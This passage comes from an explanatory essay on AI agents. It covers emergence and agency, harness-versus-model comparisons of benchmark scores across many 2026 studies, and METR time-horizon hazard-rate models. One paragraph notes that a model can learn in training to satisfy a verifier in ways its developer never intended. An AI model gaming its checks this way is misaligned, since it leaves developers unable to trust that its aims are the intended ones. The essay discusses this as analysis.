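Philosophers use the term "weak emergence" for a stronger version of this. On Mark Bedau's definition, a property is weakly emergent if the parts and their arrangement determine it completely, but the only way to derive it is to simulate the system step by step. A standard example is the Game of Life, which is played on a grid of live and dead cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Under these rules, a five-cell pattern called a glider moves one square diagonally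 every four rounds, although none of the rules is about movement. Unlike weak emergence, strong emergence would be mysterious, because the parts would not determine the property even in principle, but explaining an AI agent does not require it.

The steps that Steinberger's assistant took with the voice message were probably weakly emergent, since reading the manuals for all the programs involved would not have revealed them. Weak emergence is a modest kind of novelty, because traffic jams and many software bugs have it too. Whether agency itself comes from the assembly is a separate question. Butlin treats a plain language model as a borderline case and the townspeople as agents, partly because of their memory and stored goals, so a harness can apparently supply some of what the model lacks. But on his account, a model trained by reinforcement learning on whole runs is already an agent before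 anyone puts it into a new harness.

Language-model agents are clearly new in degree. The Alignment Forum post *Agency from a causal perspective* notes that a thermostat can choose only the heater's output, while most humans have a range of physical and verbal actions. By that measure, an agent with a shell has far more options than a thermostat, because it can run any program on the machine. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's ratings suggest that generality increased more than autonomy. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions, states both that language models have enabled new forms of autonomy and that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. These statements are compatible if the novelty is one of degree.

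Language-model agents would be a new kind of thing only if they met some condition that no earlier software met. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) proposes that an agent is essentially something that can model what would happen if it acted in different ways. A chess program does this whenever it searches ahead, though a thermostat cannot. Similarly, Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learners that search ahead with a model of their environment can act for reasons, in a reasonable sense of the phrase. Language-model agents that meet these conditions are therefore not the first programs to do so. Present agents mostly fail stricter conditions, such as developing new goals over a lifetime as a cat does, but so do the older programs.

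The best candidate for a difference in kind may be that these agents can take on almost any goal that someone can put into words, whereas AlphaGo could not book a restaurant table. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, this would count as a high degree of generality, and it is hard to see what evidence would show that it is a difference in kind. The fourth view is most convincing on this point.

### An assistant that is always on

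The personal assistant from the section on OpenClaw receives an email at three in the morning and proposes moving a client's meeting to Thursday because its user keeps Fridays free. The user set the goal of keeping Fridays free, and the assistant's model produced the subgoal of finding another day. Employees also find subgoals for goals that others set, so delegation alone cannot rule out autonomy. But an employee, unlike the assistant, has a life outside the job and can resign.

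Some of the assistant's aims may come from neither the user nor the developer, because a model can learn in training to satisfy a verifier in ways its developer never wanted. This arguably meets part of Dung's condition for high autonomy, since nobody intentionally gave the model that aim. It complicates the view that these systems are automation under delegated goals, although an unintended habit is still very different from a purpose the system has adopted for itself.

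An incoming email started the assistant through a connection the user had set up. The user was asleep and the client did not intend to activate a program, so nobody deliberately prompted this particular action. That is probably enough for minimal autonomy. Feng and colleagues would call the user an approver if the assistant had to ask before replying to the client. If it could reply without asking, it would be closer to their highest level of autonomy but would not reach it, because the user can still send a message that changes what it does.

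Between emails, the model computes nothing for this user. The gateway program keeps running, and the notes and schedule remain on disk. The user could replace the model with one from another company and keep the same notes, goals and chat history. It would be unclear whether this was the same assistant with a new model or a new assistant using the old one's files.

The assistant could even change its goal, if it has permission to edit its notes. If it deleted the line about keeping Fridays free, later runs would ignore that goal until the user put the line back. But nothing in this design would make free Fridays gradually matter less with each lost client, as Butlin thinks would happen with a human desire. The model might point out the conflict and suggest a change, depending on its training and on what is in its context that day.

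## How much the surrounding software adds when the model is held fixed

The more an agent's ability comes from the surrounding software, or harness, rather than the trained model, the more its success rate should change when the model is moved to another harness. Many researchers tested this in 2026 by running the same model on the same tasks in different harnesses. Some found no difference they could distinguish from chance, while others found gaps of more than 25 percentage points for a single model.

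### What changes when the harness changes

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of agents on medical tasks, divides the harness's work into building the context, carrying out actions and deciding when to stop. Swapping the harness replaces all three but does not change the model's policy π, the probability that the model takes each action in a given context.

Scores can then vary for four reasons: the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and chance differences between runs. An interaction means that a harness suits some models better than others. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, using 63 hard command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4. The table shows two of its five models in two of its harnesses: OpenHands, a large open-source platform, and PI, a much leaner program (apparently the same Pi that OpenClaw uses).

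| | OpenHands | PI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 30.2% | 43.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 60.3% | 54.8% |
| Average | 53.2% | 45.2% | 49.2% |

On average, GPT-6 Astra scored 11.1 points higher than Claude, and OpenHands scored 7.9 points higher than PI. If the model and harness effects simply added together, Claude would score 49.2 − 5.6 + 4.0 = 47.6% in OpenHands. It scored 9.5 points more than that, and each of the other three results also differs from its prediction by 9.5 points. Measured by squared effects, the interaction between model and harness accounts for about 66% of the variation in the table, the model for 22% and the harness for 11%. Claude scored higher than GPT-6 Astra in OpenHands but lower in PI, so which model seems better depends on the harness used to test them.

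### Large gaps and what lies behind them

The most striking result comes from the chip company NVIDIA, which reports that its AVO system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games. NVIDIA compares a complete agent system with what it calls a "model baseline", so the result shows how much a system can add to a very capable model, but not how AVO would perform against another well-developed harness.

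In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared whole harnesses and preregistered the hypotheses. GAIA tests general assistants with questions that require web search, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Starace gave 139 of these questions, from two difficulty levels, to five models in three harnesses, with three attempts at each question. The baseline was a plain ReAct loop. The second harness divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater that reviewed progress. In the third, the model wrote a complete plan and then carried it out in a fresh context.

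The largest gap was on the harder questions, where Claude Opus 4.7 was right 56% of the time in the plain loop and 84% of the time with the planner, actor and rater. These figures exclude runs that crashed because of a faulty connection to Anthropic's web tool. If those runs count as failures, Opus's gap falls from 28 points to 14.

The plain loop also differed in its tools, giving the model a web browser where the other two harnesses gave it a search tool and a text editor. Comparisons with the plain loop therefore measure the combined effect of tools and structure, as Starace acknowledges. The two elaborate harnesses had identical tools and helped Opus by nearly the same amount, even though they organised the work differently, so something they shared probably produced most of the gain. That could be the search tool or the explicit planning stage, but the experiment cannot separate their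 effects. Planning may also have helped more than it usually would, because Starace had switched off the models' own reasoning to limit costs.

Structure clearly mattered for the weakest model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It got only 22.6% of the easier questions right when it had to write a plan and then execute it, about 23 points lower than with its best harness. It did much better with the harness that combined a planner, actor and rater, which used the same tools.

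Some gaps in scores reflect how well researchers have connected a harness to the test. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) ran OpenClaw with the model GLM 5.1 on 350 real bug reports. In a minimal set-up, the model had to write out its changes as a patch, a text in a strict format that lists every altered line. The scoring program could not apply 69% of these patches, and the agent solved 19.3% of the tasks. When the researchers let the model edit the files directly and had their own software produce the patch, the same model and harness solved 71.2%.

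Zheng and colleagues compared seven harnesses on three models, with full connections in place, and ran every combination three times. The gap between the best and worst harness was 24.3 points with Qwen 3.6-flash and 10.2 points with both GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. OpenClaw came second every time, 1.9 points behind a similar assistant called Hermes Agent. Much of the spread came from GenericAgent, a harness that aims to use as few tokens as possible, and from a version of it that an automatic search had modified. Without those two harnesses, the gap falls to 10.3 points with Qwen, 4.4 with GLM and 5.6 with DeepSeek.

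Scores from well-regarded harnesses can also differ by nearly 10 points when the task is to write a whole program. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used ProgramBench, where an agent has to recreate an existing program from scratch. Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9% in mini-SWE-agent, the harness of about a hundred lines, 51.7% in the open-source product OpenCode and 52.3% in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro improved by 7 to 8 points across the same harnesses. Hu and colleagues also ran their models with reasoning switched off.

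### Shares of the variation

Gundlach and colleagues used Holistic Agent Leaderboard data on 18 models and eight benchmarks to examine whether harnesses or models account for more of the variation in agents' performance. The leaderboard typically runs a model both in a general-purpose harness and in one written for the benchmark. In their regression, the benchmark and the cost of the run accounted for about 52% of the variation in scores. Adding the harness to these improved the prediction more than adding the model did.

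This is the strongest statistical result in favour of assembly, but it concerns performance at a given price. The regression controls for cost, so a harness that costs more counts as worse even if it solves just as many tasks. Most of the comparisons use the same baseline, a general-purpose harness in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach and colleagues warn that many of their results depend on this choice, and that the specialised harnesses may fit their benchmarks too closely to work as well elsewhere.

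Shares of this kind depend on which harnesses and models are in the sample, so no single percentage can express the harness's share of agents' ability in general. In the averages that Zheng and colleagues report, the model accounts for 77% of the variation across all 21 combinations, the harness for 18% and the interaction for 5%. Leaving out GenericAgent and its modified version cuts the harness's share to 6% and raises the model's to 91%. Adding a harness with no shell would raise the harness's share and lower the model's.

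### Small gaps and the effect of a rerun

METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, tests most models in its own simple harnesses. Sceptics expected commercial harnesses to do much better, so in February 2026 METR compared Claude Opus 4.5 in a ReAct loop with the same model in Claude Code. It also compared GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe, a METR harness that generates several possible actions before each step and rates them. METR then recalculated the results on many random resamplings of its data. Claude Code beat the ReAct loop in 50.7% of these samples, which is close to chance, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

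The commercial harnesses may have been at a disadvantage because people mostly use them interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, though no user was present. METR also worried that Claude Code needed more tokens, but giving it four times as many barely changed the result. Codex looks better on the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, where GPT-5 scored 49.6% in Codex and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent, according to *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026). However, the leaderboard submissions may have differed in more than the harness.

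In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) reduced the risk that the models had seen the tasks in training by using private company code and contest problems that appeared after their training data ended. On 80 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, which works with any company's models. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. These differences are small but uncertain. For Opus, the 95% interval runs from 10.0 points in favour of deepagents to 7.5 points in favour of Anthropic's harness.

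Opus's average may also combine two opposite effects. Anthropic's harness scored 9.0 points lower than deepagents on the 61 tasks from company code and 23.7 points higher on the 19 contest problems. These differences nearly cancel when weighted by the number of tasks. Arjmandi chose this division after seeing the results, so the pattern is a hypothesis that needs a separate test.

Few researchers have measured how much an agent's score changes when they run it again unchanged. Token selection is partly random, so the same agent solves a somewhat different set of tasks each time. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) compared this variation with the effect of changing the model or the harness, which is the software around the model. They ran seven models in three harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 45 of the hardest bugs in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically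 changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks. Switching harnesses also changed 13%, and switching models changed 26%. They cite a similar contrast from a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, where scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness.

The rerun figure can be used to estimate roughly how much scores in other studies would vary by chance between runs. Suppose a rerun changes the outcome of a share *f* of *n* tasks, and each change is independently as likely to be a gain as a loss. The difference between the two scores then has a standard deviation of about √(*f*/*n*). With *f* = 0.13, this is 5.1 percentage points for 50 tasks and 1.9 for 350.

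In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found gaps of 0 to 8 points. The largest gap is about 1.6 standard deviations, so chance could easily have produced it. Claude's 27-point drop between OpenHands and PI is about six standard deviations for 63 tasks, which makes chance a much less plausible explanation.

Liu and Han also ran four of the models on another 447 bugs, enough to detect smaller effects. On average, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. The difference was this small even though Claude Code sends the model 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call, while mini-SWE-agent sends 800. Results from a single run could still be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other in the first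 run, but in the second, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points.

Hu and colleagues found larger gaps, perhaps partly because their models had reasoning switched off. When Liu and Han turned off reasoning in one of the smaller Qwen models, its score fell 11 points in mini-SWE-agent but did not fall in Claude Code or OpenCode. With only 45 tasks, an 11-point drop is about two standard deviations, which is suggestive but not conclusive. A model that cannot reason before it acts may depend more on the structure a larger harness provides.

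The table brings the main comparisons together. All gaps are between harnesses running the same model.

| Study | Models | Tasks | Harnesses | Accuracy gap | Cost gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | 5 | 139 general questions | 3 | Up to 28 points | At least 1.8× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 | 8 benchmarks | One general, others mostly specialised | Varies in size and direction | Up to about 100× at equal accuracy |
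| Zheng and colleagues | 3 | 350 bug reports | 7 | 10 to 24 points | 4 to 8× |
| Li and colleagues | 5 | 282 tasks from 3 benchmarks | 4, plus Claude Code or Codex | Up to 27 points | At least 4× |
| Hu and colleagues | 2 | 200 programs to recreate | 3 existing ones | 8 to 9 points | Not given in money |
| METR | 2 | METR's own tasks | 2 per model | Not significant | Not reported |
| Arjmandi | 2 | 80 private tasks | 2 per model | About 1 point | 1.2 to 1.6× |
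| Vats and Golev | 2 | 50 command-line tasks | 3 | 0 to 8 points | About 40× in tokens |
| Liu and Han | 7 | 492 bugs, plus two other benchmarks | 3 | Mostly under 5 points, at most 14 | Under 1.1× to 4× |

The smallest gaps come from comparisons of mature harnesses on software tasks. This supports a version of the second view, that once a model has a competent harness, replacing it with another usually makes little difference to how many bugs the agent fixes. But these comparisons cannot show that a harness contributes nothing. Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent all run the model in a loop, execute its commands and return the results, so the difference between their scores does not measure what those shared functions contribute. Someone who credits assembly can therefore accept every small gap in the table and still argue that both harnesses contained the essential assembly.

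### When a model and a harness fit badly

Li and colleagues read matched runs, in which the same model attempted the same task in different harnesses, to find out why a harness can help one model and hurt another. In ten such pairs, they identified 192 moments when the agent received a sign of failure and could have acted on it. The model initiated the response in 180 of them. The harnesses usually differed in whether they gave the model a usable message about the failure.

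PI's shell, for example, has no default time limit. If a command never finishes, the run stalls and the model gets no output to respond to. This happened in 34 runs on two of the benchmarks. GPT-6 Astra set its own time limit on most of its commands, which probably helps explain why it did so well in PI.

OpenHands has a different weakness. It ends a run when the model repeats the same failing action, and it stopped 55 runs this way. Kimi K3 accounted for 48 of these, because it kept calling the edit tool without supplying the required text. Kimi scored highest in a harness built on the openJiuwen agent framework, where it beat its score in the next-best harness by 5.6 to 11.1 points on all three benchmarks. When a model's output reached the length limit, the openJiuwen harness kept the partial reasoning and prompted the model to continue. It resumed 100 runs this way across the models, and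 48 of them scored above zero.

Liu and Han found a similar cause for their clearest exception. Qwen3.8-27B's solve rate on the 447 bugs was 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses. In 34 of the OpenCode runs, the model's output reached the length limit. OpenCode did not prompt it to continue, and 33 of those runs failed. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though this improvement could be due to chance.

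These cases show that *r*, the share of errors an agent repairs, depends on the harness as well as on the model and the environment. A harness can reduce *r* to zero by stopping the run or failing to return an error to the model, even if the model could have made the repair. Most of the harness details determine whether the model can use an ability it already has, which fits the second view. The cases also show how much an agent can lose because of a single missing time limit.

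The harness can matter just as much when context is short. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) limited a model to 20,480 tokens of context, and one configuration of a harness solved 72 of 169 bugs while another solved 43. The better one shortened old tool results as the context filled and responded when the agent repeated itself or stalled. By contrast, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent performed about the same when the models had much larger context windows.

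A model does not always get its highest score with its own developer's harness. Claude Opus 5 did so with Claude Code on two of the three benchmarks that Li and colleagues used, but on Terminal-Bench 4 it scored 7.9 points lower with Claude Code than with OpenHands. GPT-6 Astra did not get its highest score with Codex on any of the three. If companies do design their models and harnesses together, as Gundlach and colleagues suspect, the advantage is too small to show up consistently in these results.

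### Why costs differ more than accuracy

Two agents can take very different numbers of steps to fix the same bug, so the harness can affect cost even when the model is the same. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in PI and $19.94 in DeepSeek's harness, yet it scored 8 points higher in PI. In Liu and Han's tests with GLM-5.3-Flash, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. With Claude Opus 5.5, all three harnesses cost nearly the same per attempt.

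Liu and Han attribute these differences to the instructions that the harness sends with every call, how much of the history it keeps, and how many calls the model makes. The first section's formula for the tokens sent by *n* calls, *np* + *kn*(*n* − 1)/2, shows how these combine. On the hardest bugs, DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 104 calls in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If the first input, *p*, contained only the standard instructions and each call added *k* = 1,000 tokens, Claude Code would send about 7.1 million tokens and mini-SWE-agent about 10.0 million. Because the *k* term grows with the square of the number of calls, mini-SWE-agent sends more text despite its much shorter instructions, as it did in the experiment.

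The most extreme ratios should be read with some caution. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness, even though both made a similar number of calls. With Qwen 3.6 Plus, Goose's total averages only about 750 tokens per call. That is less than the 800 tokens that mini-SWE-agent uses for its instructions alone, so Goose's count almost certainly omits much of the text sent to the model. Vats and Golev list differences in token accounting as a possible cause. Arjmandi withdrew an earlier set of cost figures because the software had counted some stored text twice.

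The roughly 100-fold saving that Gundlach and colleagues report is also an extreme case, in which a specialised harness matched the accuracy of the general-purpose one. They estimate that models become about ten times cheaper per year at a fixed level of performance, so switching to the specialised harness would be worth roughly two years of progress. However, Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one harness nearly doubled its token use without significantly improving its score.

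### Whether stronger models need less harness

Both the threshold argument and the bitter lesson suggest that harnesses should matter less as models improve. Some results fit this prediction well. Hu and colleagues ran five Qwen models of increasing strength on 300 bugs from SWE-bench Pro. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest model to 2.7 with the strongest. On SWE-bench Verified's public leaderboard, OpenHands led mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and by 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet.

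micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, found a similar trend in newer models. This blog post analyses tests by the finance-software company Ramp, which ran coding agents both in their own harnesses and in a generic one that offered only a shell. GPT-6 Luna, with an intelligence score of 21 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, lost 9.8 points in the generic harness. Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 62, lost 0.4 points, and Claude Opus 5.5, with 52, gained 3.4.

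Across all 13 models, the intelligence score accounted for 30% of the variation in these losses. A trend at least this strong would appear about one time in twenty if there were no real relationship (*p* = 0.051). GPT-6.1 Terra lost 9.8 points and Muse Wonder only 0.8, even though their intelligence scores are almost the same (42 and 41). Each model's native harness was a different program, so a large loss may reflect a good native harness rather than a model that depends on its harness.

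Starace had predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the harness, but found the opposite on the harder GAIA questions. With crashed runs excluded, the gap was 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, the most capable of the three Claude models. The prediction held on the easier questions, where the gap fell from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The missing search tool complicates the result because a stronger model might make better use of a good tool, but the harness would still matter more to the stronger model in that case.

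Hu and colleagues' results also reverse on harder work. On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent. On GitTaskBench, where agents must work out how to use existing code for a practical task, the advantage likewise appeared only in models above a certain strength. With the DeepSeek models on SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode helped the early R1 very little and the middle models more, but led by only 0.6 points with the strongest. Hu and colleagues suggest that a complex harness is too difficult for weak models to use well and is no longer necessary for strong ones.

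The same pattern can appear even if a better harness helps every model equally. Suppose the chance of success is 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), where *x* rises with the model's ability and falls with the difficulty of the task, and that a better harness adds 0.5 to *x* for every model. A model that succeeds 50% of the time improves by 12 percentage points, to 62%. A model at 5% improves by about 3 points, and one at 95% by about 2. As models improve on a fixed set of tasks, the gain therefore grows and then shrinks. On harder tasks, the gain is largest for stronger models than it is on easier ones.

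Differences in how much room models have to improve account for much of the disagreement about how much a harness adds. Opus did well on the easier GAIA questions in every harness but could still improve on the harder ones, and the newest Qwen and DeepSeek models were far from mastering ProgramBench. This does not explain why a change of harness affects models of similar strength so differently. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra were both frontier models, but on Terminal-Bench 4 the choice of harness moved Claude's score by 27 points and GPT's by 11. Claude solved 19 of the 63 tasks in one harness and 36 in another, so even a model this strong could gain a great deal from a harness that suited it better.

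## How success falls as tasks get longer

If errors accumulated at a steady rate, an agent's chance of success would fall exponentially as its tasks got longer. METR, whose comparison of harnesses was described in the last section, has collected most of the data that can test this. It measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes rather than by the number of steps an agent takes, which varies with the harness.

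### From timed experts to a time horizon

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the experts are skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They do each task as quickly as they can, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one expert takes 2 hours and another takes 8, the length is 4 hours. An agent then attempts the same task several times, with much the same instructions and tools, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.

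METR next fits a logistic curve for each agent. In the notation of METR's March 2026 note on the statistics, with the logarithms multiplied out, the curve is

P(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the task's length in human time. The numbers *h* and *β* are the ones that make the agent's observed successes and failures most probable. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives 50%, so *h* is the agent's 50% time horizon. The larger *β* is, the more sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The horizon for any other success rate *p* is

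*h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*β*).

METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. A *β* of 0.6 roughly reproduces METR's results for that model and gives an 80% horizon of 12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. An agent can therefore have an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert about 12 hours, but be 80% reliable only on tasks that take the expert up to a little over an hour.

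The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an agent can do, not how long it can run. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 12 hours may take an agent a few. Conversely, Auto-GPT could run all night, although GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes.

A long task must also be one connected piece of work. METR does not count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or many copies of a model could do them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Early errors should do the most harm on tasks like this.

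### The trend since 2019

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. It found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and gave these estimates:

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
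| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1.0 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |

METR corrected a statistical mistake in March, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos, its tasks were almost too easy to measure the best models, and it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

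METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the new set includes much longer tasks. Citing The Information, he puts GPT-6 Astra's level at tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time at 3.6 months. Horizons grow tenfold in a year at that rate, compared with a little more than threefold when they double every seven months.

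The doubling time depends on the period and the tasks. On the January set, it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. On the older set, the doubling times for the same periods were 165 and 109 days. The November figure is about 110 days, so growth has been much faster than the original seven-month doubling time, but it may not have sped up during 2026.

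### A constant hazard rate

Doubling times describe how agents improve from one model to the next, while the argument about accumulating errors concerns how a single agent's success falls as its tasks get longer. METR suggested a connection in the summary of its 2025 paper, where it said that agents struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) revises his earlier view, had proposed the simplest model of this kind. It uses the hazard rate, which is the chance of failing at a given point in a task, given no failure so far. Suppose the hazard rate is always *λ* per hour. The chance of getting through a short interval of *d* hours is then 1 − *λd*. A task of *t* hours contains *t*/*d* such intervals, so the chance of completing it is

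*S*(*t*) = (1 − *λd*)^(*t*/*d*).

This is the *p*ⁿ formula with each step lasting *d* hours. As *d* shrinks towards zero, the expression approaches e^(−*λt*). If *T* is the length at which success falls to one half, then *λ* = ln 2/*T*, and

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*).

*T* is the agent's half-life, which is also its 50% time horizon. Under this model, *T* determines the entire curve, so the agent's 80% horizon is always 32% of *T* and its 99% horizon is about one seventieth of *T*.

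### A hazard rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard rate is really constant by fitting a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying survival times, to METR's data. It adds one parameter, *k*:

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*).

The hazard rate is now (*k* ln 2/*T*)(*t*/*T*)^(*k* − 1). If *k* is 1, the rate is constant and the formula reduces to Ord's. If *k* is greater than 1, the rate rises with time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If *k* is less than 1, the rate falls, so the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

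Hamilton found *k* below 1 for every model, and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. People attempting the same tasks had a *k* of about 0.37. Ord, who describes the models' values as clustering around 0.6, accepted the correction on 4 February 2026 because *k* was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since, as he points out, adding a parameter always improves the fit.

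The table compares three agents, each with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

| | *k* = 1 (constant) | *k* = 0.6 | *k* = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 20-hour tasks | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success on 100-hour tasks | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |
| 80% horizon | 3.2 hours | 1.5 hours | 28 minutes |
| 99% horizon | 9 minutes | 31 seconds | 0.4 seconds |

A lower *k* means a higher success rate on tasks longer than 10 hours and a lower one on shorter tasks. With *k* = 0.6, the hazard rate is about 10% per hour after one hour and 4% per hour after ten, compared with a constant rate of 7%.

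The compounding formula *p*ⁿ greatly underestimates success on very long tasks, where it predicts one success in a thousand and the Weibull curve predicts about one in sixteen. It also overestimates success on short tasks. Under Hamilton's curve, the agent is right 99% of the time only on tasks that take a person half a minute, so someone who needs that reliability has more reason to worry than under LeCun's formula.

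Progress so far has lengthened *T* without clearly changing *k*. Hamilton found no relationship between a model's *k* and its size, although larger models had lower hazard rates overall. If *k* stays the same, the 99% horizon will grow only in proportion to the 50% horizon. Ord was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5's fitted *k* was like that of other models, even though its excellent 50% horizon and ordinary 80% horizon suggested a human-like *k*. He suspects noise, because each model's estimate is based on little data.

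### Why unequal tasks can produce the same curve

METR's data record whether each attempt succeeded, but not when the failed attempts went wrong. Hamilton's curve is therefore based on comparing short tasks with long ones, not on tracking any agent through a task. The fall in the hazard rate could come from differences between tasks, even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works.

Suppose an agent faces two kinds of task in equal numbers. It handles one kind badly, with a constant hazard rate and a half-life of 4 hours, and the other well, with a constant hazard rate and a half-life of 35 hours. Its overall success rate on tasks of length *t* is

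½ · 2^(−*t*/4) + ½ · 2^(−*t*/35).

This gives success rates of 50% at 10 hours and 35% at 20 hours, the same as the Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6. The average hazard rate falls from nearly 10% per hour at the start to under 3% at 20 hours, although the risk within each kind of task stays constant. By 20 hours, 96% of the successes come from the kind of task that the agent handles well.

Tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for agents. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a range that included the model's time horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had had a 50% chance of success, all six attempts would have had the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

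Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of the sets of repeated attempts, the attempts either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if only the time a task takes humans mattered. A 50% horizon is therefore less useful than it seems for predicting the next attempt at a particular task, because the agent may nearly always complete that task or nearly always fail it.

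These figures show that tasks differ, but the differences may not account for the whole fall in the hazard rate. Hamilton acknowledges that length and difficulty are almost inseparable in METR's data. Sinha and colleagues held difficulty constant in their adding experiment, where every turn required the same kind of sum, and models without intermediate reasoning still got worse over successive turns. This is some evidence against the idea that agents naturally become less likely to fail as a task goes on. The evidence would be stronger if the experiment had included agents that receive feedback and can repair their work.

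The human value of *k* is equally ambiguous. Hamilton suggests that people are better at correcting errors, so someone who understands a task well enough to get through the first few minutes rarely fails later. But the human data combine people of different ability, and according to METR's note on the limits of the method, they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. Either could lower *k* without any difference in how people recover from mistakes.

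### Why the data cannot settle the tails

METR's logistic curve also implies a falling hazard rate on long tasks, and it fits the data about as well as the Weibull curve. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the logistic for seven others, with a slight overall advantage for the logistic. In March, METR tested eleven alternatives by leaving out one family of related tasks at a time and predicting its results from the others. Several curves, including the Weibull, did about equally well. The best was a simpler logistic curve with the same *β* for every model.

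The two curves nearly coincide in the middle. A logistic curve has the same slope at *T* as a Weibull curve with *k* = 0.6 when *β* is 2*k* ln 2, or about 0.83. If *T* is 10 hours, this logistic curve predicts 36% success at 20 hours and an 80% horizon of 1.9 hours, while the Weibull curve predicts 35% and 1.5 hours. These differences would be hard to detect with a couple of hundred tasks.

The logistic and Weibull curves diverge at the extremes. As tasks become very short, the logistic failure rate shrinks in proportion to *t*^0.83, and the Weibull rate only in proportion to *t*^0.6. The logistic 99% horizon is therefore 2.4 minutes, nearly five times the Weibull horizon of 31 seconds. Ord puts the gap at a factor of twenty for the curves fitted to METR's data. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because it seems more plausible before considering the data, but concludes that nobody knows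 the 99% horizon.

This uncertainty affects forecasts of when agents will become reliable. For an agent to be 99% reliable on one-hour tasks, its 50% horizon would have to be about 69 hours with a constant hazard rate, about 250 hours with the logistic curve above, and about 1,160 hours with the Weibull curve. If the 50% horizon is now 40 hours, or one working week, and doubles every 3.6 months, agents would reach these levels in roughly 3, 10 and 17 months respectively.

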